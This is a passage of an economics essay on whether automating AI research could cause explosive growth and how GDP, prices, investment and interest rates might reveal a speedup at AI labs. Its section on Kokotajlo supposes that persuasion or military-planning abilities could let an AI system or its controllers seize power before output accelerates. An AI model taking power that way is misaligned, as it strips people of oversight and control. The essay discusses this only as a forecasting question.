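Working out how a speedup would spread requires a different kind of model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a *semi-endogenous* growth model, in which technology improves through research but each further improvement takes more research than the last. The model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in others more productive.

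One feedback loop is technological and runs between research sectors. For example, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, which improve the software. A second, economic loop runs through the rest of the economy, where better technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Diminishing returns work against both loops, because the easiest ideas tend to come first. Growth becomes *explosive*, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

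The simplest case has only one sector, AI software, in which AI does all the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this case with a number $r$, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when $r$ is above one and fades when it is below one, because diminishing returns then dominate.

Suppose a lab takes one year to make its software twice as efficient. The lab can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, the next doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r-1}$ years.

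| $r$ | Second doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes | Time until the doublings pile up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 years | 3.3 years | never |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 years | 0.63 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 years | 0.40 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 years | 0.27 years | 3.6 years |

With $r$ at 1.5, successive doublings take 1, 0.79, 0.63 and 0.50 years, and so on, and their total never exceeds about 4.8 years. The equations therefore imply infinitely efficient software before the end of the fifth year, which economists call a *singularity*. Nothing real becomes infinite, so a singularity in a model means that growth accelerates until some limit outside the model stops it.

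Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill, using historical data, found central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years.

The condition that $r$ stays the same is demanding. In the simple model above, with $r$ at 1.5, research becomes ten times as fast only once software is 1,000 times as efficient. Past data provides little evidence about whether ideas would still be as easy to find by then.

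Several sectors can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the returns to research in software and in chips, both below one. Let $s_{12}$ be the boost that software research gets from better chips and $s_{21}$ the boost that chip research gets from better software, each measured relative to the diminishing returns in the sector receiving it. In a two-sector model of this sort, growth is explosive if

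$$s_{12}\,s_{21} > (1-r_1)(1-r_2).$$

If $r_1$ is 0.6 and $r_2$ is 0.3, the right-hand side is $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$. Boosts of 0.6 and 0.5 multiply to 0.30, which is just above 0.28 and therefore enough. The economic loop helps in the same way, because higher output pays for more research in both sectors.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, the simulation produces a singularity within six years.

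The simulation isn't a forecast for 2032. It assumes full automation of software research, which the labs haven't achieved, and it extends recent trends far beyond anything in the data. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They consider full automation within a few years a serious possibility, but not a certainty.

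Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the scenarios described earlier, in which research adds almost nothing to growth by 2030. Those scenarios include little more than the economic loop. When AI also does the research itself, the technological loop begins to operate, and the result is a singularity. The two papers don't contradict each other because their assumptions differ, and quoting either number without its assumptions leaves out most of the information.

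Explosive progress in software would not necessarily cause explosive GDP growth. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that automating research alone may not transform growth, whereas fully automating production would. At present, capital and labour are complements, so people's limited time limits output however good the machines become.

Faster TFP growth would raise output growth much more if machines could do all the work in production. When capital earns a third of income, a lasting rise of 1 percentage point in TFP growth eventually raises output growth by $1/(1-\tfrac13) = 1.5$ points, because companies invest part of the extra output. If machines could replace workers completely, and land and other natural resources earned 5% of income, capital would earn the other 95% and output growth would rise by $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ points, about 13 times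 as much. Until AI can replace labour in most of the economy, only the smaller multiplier applies to a research speedup.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose calculation about infinite software appeared earlier, doubts that automating research would make growth explode. Bazzichi and colleagues summarise his argument as follows. Research contains *weak links*, steps that are hard to improve and that come to limit the whole process as everything else gets faster.

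Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with six weeks of coding and analysis followed by a four-week training run. If AI does the coding and analysis 100 times as fast, the project takes just over four weeks, so research is about 2.5 times as fast. Making the AI another 100 times faster would hardly help. In general, if AI does a share $a$ of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes $1/(1-a)$ times as fast.

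In other models, fast steps can make up for slow ones. Bazzichi and colleagues use an elasticity of one between research tasks. In their formula, making AI 100 times as productive at 60% of the tasks multiplies research effort by $100^{0.6}$, or about 16. This speedup is six times as large as the one in the ten-week project, with the same AI and share of tasks. There is very little evidence on which formula describes AI research better. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

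Weak links needn't stop an acceleration if AI keeps removing them. In the ten-week example, AI does 60% of the work. If it later does 80%, research is 5 times as fast as at the start. At 90% it is 10 times as fast, and at 95%, 20 times. The pace doubles each time AI takes on half of the remaining work. This is presumably why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

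So Jones and Davidson and colleagues can agree that the slowest tasks set the pace and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on how quickly they expect AI to take over those tasks. Anthropic's figures support both sides. A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is extremely fast. But if the other 74% of the work took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. (The real speedup could be larger, since AI also helps with the work that people still supervise closely.)

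### Experiments, data and customers

Computing power may be the most important weak link in AI research. A lab can run a million AI researchers and still have to test their ideas on the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software progress alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Small experiments would remove this constraint if their results carried over to large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, so the question is open.

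Training runs are another constraint, because they can take three months or more. Labs can keep improving an existing model in the meantime, and more efficient methods can shorten the runs, but it isn't clear how much either can help. Data may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but in biology, checking an answer may take months in a laboratory.

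Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and that the evidence is mixed. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on Davidson and colleagues' model. The group, which also includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, knows more than most people about how labs do research.

Faster research in AI also won't speed up other sciences by the same amount. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Hao and others on natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Some of this difference in output may be because productive scientists took up AI first. In drug research, other studies found the largest benefits for moderately novel drugs and for companies that already knew the field well enough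 to spot false leads.

A discovery still has to be put to use. AI could make designing a vaccine much faster, for example, but someone would still have to manufacture the doses, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time. Chan and colleagues, who give this example, accept that even AI systems far better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

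Economists who expect slow adoption, such as Acemoglu, can therefore be right about GDP even if Davidson and colleagues are right about software. Moll and Imas hold roughly this combination of views. Over the next two or three years, their position seems more plausible than a singularity in GDP, because most of the delays they expect are outside the labs, where faster AI research does little to shorten them. Over ten years, its plausibility depends much more on whether AI learns to do the physical and organisational work that causes the delays.

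### How fast the weight could grow

AI could start to affect national figures through explosive growth, but also through a continued rise in the sector's weight. Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI GDP was about 0.8% of US GDP in 2025 and was growing about 145% a year in current dollars. It is broader than the frontier labs' weight, but it shows how quickly such a weight can change.

The table shows the results if that growth continues, calculated with the share rule. The last column uses the earlier test, under which growth has to be 3 points above trend to stand out in a single year.

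| | Share of GDP | Growth added if productivity doubles that year, points | Productivity multiple needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8% | 0.55 | 43 |
| One year later | 2.0% | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Two years later | 4.8% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Three years later | 11.8% | 8.2 | 1.3 |

(Allowing for growth of about 4.5% a year in GDP itself lowers the later shares to 1.9%, 4.4% and 10.3%.)

The trend can't last, because AI would exceed the whole of GDP during the sixth year. It could end much sooner. Five percent of GDP is about $1.6 trillion a year, and customers would have to take that money from other spending. Even information technology as a whole has stayed below 5% since 1985. To get well past that level, AI companies would probably have to take over a large amount of work that employers now pay people to do.

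Competition between labs could also hold the share down, as could falling prices if AI services are complements. Shortages of chips, electricity or finance could slow the construction of data centres. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat from September to November 2026. That period is too short to show that the trend has ended, but it does show that growth of 145% a year isn't guaranteed.

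If the trend did continue for two more years, an economist looking only at GDP might conclude that AI had suddenly started to work, even though the pace of improvement had not changed. In the table, productivity doubles every year, but the doubling adds only 0.55 percentage points to GDP growth in the first year, which is less than many revisions to GDP growth, and 3.3 points two years later.

Weak links could make the change more abrupt. When AI goes from doing none of a job to half of it, the job gets done at most twice as fast. Going from 90% to 95% also doubles the speed, and so does going from 98% to 99%. A company might see modest benefits for years and then very large ones when AI takes over the last few steps. The same could happen to a whole industry if its companies all depended on the same missing ability, such as keeping reliable accounts for months without supervision.

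Industries would probably reach that point at different times, which would make growth in the whole economy smoother. A software company can replace a step in its work within days, while a hospital may need new equipment, retrained staff and a regulator's approval.

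## What productivity figures can tell us about the labs

A productivity figure is evidence about the labs only if a speedup would have made it noticeably more or less likely. The standard measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*, here the probability of seeing the figure without a speedup divided by the probability of seeing it with one. Bayes' rule gives the effect on someone's beliefs:

$$\text{odds against a speedup, after} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds against a speedup, before}.$$

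Suppose an economist thinks there is a 50% chance of a speedup. She gives modest growth a 60% chance without a speedup and a 55% chance with one. Modest growth is therefore 1.09 times as likely without a speedup, so observing it should lower her probability of a speedup from 50% to 48%.

For the labs, we can calculate the ratio from the earlier example, in which faster research gives AI services three doublings a year instead of one. Leave out research output, since BEA would record almost none of the gain, and assume that the statistics capture the services perfectly. If services have a weight of 0.5%, the speedup adds $\delta = 0.69$ points a year to growth. Suppose also that annual growth follows a bell curve around a known trend, with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1.5$ points. If growth then averages exactly its old trend for $n$ years, the likelihood ratio is

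$$e^{\,n\delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

| Weight of AI services | Extra growth from the speedup, points a year | Ratio after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 1.004 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.5% | 0.69 | 1.11 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 2% | 2.8 | 5.5 | 170 | 5,100 |

With a weight of 0.5%, about the middle estimate for late 2026, a year of ordinary growth lowers a 50% belief in a speedup to 47%. Five such years lower it to 37%. Growth in the labs matters more than the passage of time, because doubling the weight quadruples the exponent, while doubling the number of years only doubles it. (The largest ratios depend on the exact shape of the bell curve, so I wouldn't bet at 5,100 to one.)

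The published figures for the year to the third quarter of 2026 are even weaker evidence. The labs' sales were much smaller for most of that year, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster only in February. If the labs' average weight was 0.25%, seven months of the speedup would have added about 0.2 points to growth. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, which lowers a 50% belief to 49.8%.

The ratio also depends on the size of the claimed speedup. If the claim is that the productivity of AI services now doubles every month, the extra growth at a weight of 0.5% would be 3.8 points, and one year of ordinary growth would be evidence against the claim by a factor of 25. Modest growth is decent evidence against the most extreme claims, provided the price indices are accurate.

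Modest growth is still slight evidence against a speedup, with a ratio of 1.11. People who believe the labs have sped up can fairly reply that Hulten's theorem predicts little change in the statistics even if they have, but the statistics would look nearly the same without a speedup.

Strong growth wouldn't prove that the labs had sped up either. With the same weight of 0.5%, a year of growth one point above trend is only 1.22 times as likely with the speedup as without it, so it would raise a 50% belief in the speedup to 55%. That increase is still too large, because companies could get the same extra growth by learning to use last year's models better, even if every lab had stopped doing research.

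### Software and half of US productivity growth

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) think AI is already visible in the official figures. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* attributes half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024, which averaged 2% a year, to software and software research. This contribution rose from 0.4 percentage points a year in 2012–2017 to 1.0 in 2017–2024, and the increase accounts for half of the acceleration in productivity growth between the two periods.

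Software's contribution to productivity growth has two parts. The *production effect* is the TFP growth of the industries that make software, multiplied by their share of the economy. These industries are about 6% of US nonfarm business, and their TFP grew 5.6% a year, which added 0.37 percentage points a year. The *use effect* comes from the software that all companies accumulate. Software capital per hour worked grew nearly 10% a year and earned about 7% of income, which added 0.67 points.

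This calculation is the value-added version of Hulten's sum plus a term for capital. The difficult step is going from software to AI, because the calculation treats all software as a reflection of AI, including payroll programs and online shops. The software industries in the data also include cloud storage and newspaper publishers, because the official categories don't separate them.

The period begins in 2017 because that is when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022, and Korinek and McKelvey estimate that all US AI production was still only about 0.35% of GDP in 2024. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that further research is needed to establish whether AI caused the acceleration. Their result is good evidence that software matters a lot, but we can infer very little from it about how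 fast frontier labs are doing research.

The paper's history of steam is more useful here. From 1760 to 1800, the British steam engine industry had a Domar weight of 0.2%. Its TFP grew about 3% a year, yet making and using steam engines together added only 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. An economist in 1800 could not have detected that effect even with perfect national accounts. From 1830 to 1860, the weight was 3.4% and the contribution was 0.29 percentage points a year.

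### Sales and prices

The best objection to dismissing economic data altogether is that if the labs were producing far more valuable research, customers should soon be paying for it. The gain should then show up in a lab's own sales, even if it were too small to notice in a $32 trillion economy.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is hard to explain unless customers find its models useful. But an acceleration would have to show up as faster growth than before. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin says that Anthropic's revenue had already grown about tenfold over the previous year.

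OpenAI is an even harder case for the objection. Its pretraining loss began falling seven times as fast in February, yet its revenue was roughly flat from September to November. Either the research gains hadn't yet made its products more attractive, or competitors took the customers. Two months of revenue data aren't enough to show which explanation is right, and neither implies that the research had slowed down.

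Quality-adjusted prices are closer to what we want, because they measure how quickly customers get more for their money. When these prices fall quickly, output can grow much more than revenue. Korinek and McKelvey compare this with *immiserizing growth*, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's term for what happens when a country keeps exporting more but its export prices fall so far that it gains nothing.

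Their index can't yet show an acceleration, however, because it ends in 2025 and applies the same trend, a 94% annual fall, to both 2024 and 2025. Detecting a break in February 2026 would require a monthly index. Even a monthly index would miss much of the gain if a lab used its discoveries to build a more capable model at the old price, because the index compares prices at fixed levels of ability.

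### Share prices and investment

Asset prices have a large advantage over GDP because investors can react to a discovery years before anyone uses it. But share prices are hard to interpret. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that hopes of rapid growth may raise share prices while fears of extinction lower them. Rapid growth could even lower share prices by itself, because it would raise interest rates and so make future profits worth less today.

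The evidence is correspondingly thin. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and found no clear effect on the S&P 500 or on Nvidia's shares. AI shares sold off sharply in October 2026, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026), eight months after OpenAI's loss curve steepened. Investors in AI companies also worry about regulation, competition and debt, so a sell-off is weak evidence about the labs' research.

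Company investment gives a stronger signal. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $381 billion in 2025, and the companies forecast about $755 billion for 2026. In their model, a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity, so a surge in investment reveals how much productivity managers expect from the new equipment. They infer that productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold for the spending to pay off.

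That figure is much larger than task-based forecasts such as Acemoglu's imply. But it measures what managers believe, and managers have overbuilt before. The investment surge also began in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely improving, so it would be a poor way to date a change in research speed.

### What interest rates imply

Chow and colleagues prefer to look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to pay more. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, makes this precise:

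$$r = \rho + \gamma g + h.$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption and $h$ is the annual probability of extinction. The number $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is one, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use growth of at least 30% a year as their benchmark for transformative AI, and interest rates have never been close to 31%. In the forum post that preceded their paper, they concluded that either such AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. They also found that real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to be higher before periods of faster growth.

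Interest rates may not reveal much if investors think transformative AI is possible but far from certain. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that, by the time a 30-year bond matures, AI has either killed everyone or made everyone so rich that an extra dollar is worth nothing. The bond's price falls by the fraction $p$, and its yield rises by $-\ln(1-p)/30$ a year. A 10% probability adds only 0.35 percentage points, and a 50% probability adds 2.3. So low rates are good evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but they don't rule out that investors see a one-in-ten chance of it.

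Rates have been rising. The US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973% in August 2026, the highest at any such auction since 2001, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). If expectations of transformative AI accounted for one percentage point of that yield, the formula would give a probability of about 26%.

Nobody knows how much of the rise in bond yields reflects expectations that AI will succeed. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Borrowing to build AI would raise rates whether or not AI succeeds. Government deficits and expected central bank rate rises were also pushing yields up. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off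 Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames deficits, because a sell-off in AI shares in early November barely moved long-term yields. Yields fell during the October sell-off, but MarketWatch attributes that to investors moving into safe assets.

The theory also faces objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings much better goods and not just more of the existing ones, people may want to save for them, which would lower rates. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because people save more when they can't tell whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

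Yields have tended to *fall* around model releases, which is the most troublesome finding for the theory. Andrews and Farboodi find average declines of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, lasting about six weeks. They divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that moved it earlier.

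In a simple model, this would mean that investors responded to faster AI progress by expecting less consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless wealth. Other explanations are at least as plausible. AI may shift income to wealthy people who save a lot, or investors may think it will help the government repay its debts. The data don't show which explanation is right. If good news about AI can lower interest rates as well as raise them, the level of rates is a much weaker guide to AI progress than Chow and colleagues originally suggested.

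In the March interview, Halperin thinks interest rates make 30% growth in the near future look unlikely, but says even 5% growth would be hard to detect from them. A lab speedup that adds 0.69 points to growth is far below that.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using GDP as a metric for a different reason. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that even a perfectly measured acceleration in GDP might come too late to be a useful warning. He cares about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could easily come years before world output speeds up.

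He argues that some AI abilities would accelerate the economy only after companies had built factories, tested products and displaced competitors. Other abilities, such as persuasion or military planning, might let an AI system or the people controlling it take power sooner. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers but cheap for a political faction. Governments or companies might also hoard their best systems, which is close to an acceleration confined to labs.

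Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't really take off until about 1850. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's post cited historical data suggesting that growth was already picking up by 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, but thought most of his argument still held.

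Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wasn't convinced. He expects economic growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies can develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies. On this view, each generation of AI would have months or years to affect the economy before a substantially better one arrived.

Events since 2020 support each of them in part. AI products have spread quickly, as Christiano expected, and the labs' revenues are the best evidence of that spread. But new models have replaced old ones within months, often before most firms had reorganised their work around any of them. That makes it easier for AI's abilities to advance well before GDP reflects them. Regulation could widen the gap further. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from transforming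 industries such as housing and medicine.

Kokotajlo's argument implies that anyone who plans to wait for GDP to accelerate before taking AI risks seriously is assuming that the acceleration will come before a point of no return. The argument doesn't establish that such a point is near, and Kokotajlo says that growth could come first.

### A separate account for AI

Statistical agencies could publish much more useful figures without changing GDP. AI production is currently spread over dozens of industry categories, including cloud computing, software publishing and professional services. Korinek and McKelvey propose bringing it together in an AI *satellite account*, a set of tables that follows the rules of the national accounts but covers a single activity. BEA has already published a satellite account for the digital economy.

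A satellite account for AI could report spending on AI compute, physical computing capacity and the quality-adjusted output of AI services. This would partly address the complaint, made in an opinion piece published by the IMF (2026), that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital outlays and understates its wider effects by missing spillovers. The account could separate the spending from the services, but spillovers would still be hard to measure.

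Even a very rough account would be much more sensitive to a speedup than GDP is. Suppose an index shows AI services normally improving 16-fold a year, which is four doublings, and is typically wrong by a factor of two, or one doubling. If the pace of improvement doubled, services would go through eight doublings in a year, and the extra four would be four times the typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a year in which the index showed only the usual four doublings would be about 3,000 times as likely without a speedup as with one, compared with 1.11 times in the GDP example.

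The labs would have to supply some of the data. The split of compute between research and customers matters most, because Korinek and McKelvey had to assume it was even. Agencies would also need the labs' profit margins to tell a real fall in costs from a price war. Publishing the results could be difficult, because agencies usually withhold figures that would reveal a single company's business, and OpenAI and Anthropic make up a large part of this industry.

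Agencies would also need to start soon. Korinek and McKelvey note that counting research as investment was proposed decades before it was put into practice. Under the 2025 revision of the international guidelines, countries should count data as a separate asset, but Bontadini and colleagues expect that change to take years as well. They cite a survey suggesting that British firms' investment in data is worth about 10% of the market sector's value added, more than twice their investment in software, so the existing accounts may be missing a lot of investment.

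Even a good AI account would miss discoveries that a lab hadn't yet put into a product, because statisticians value research at cost. Detecting them would require measurements from inside the labs, such as OpenAI's record of pretraining loss or the share of research work that AI completes. An agency could ask every lab to report these measurements on the same schedule and with the same definitions, so that no lab could publish only when its numbers looked good.
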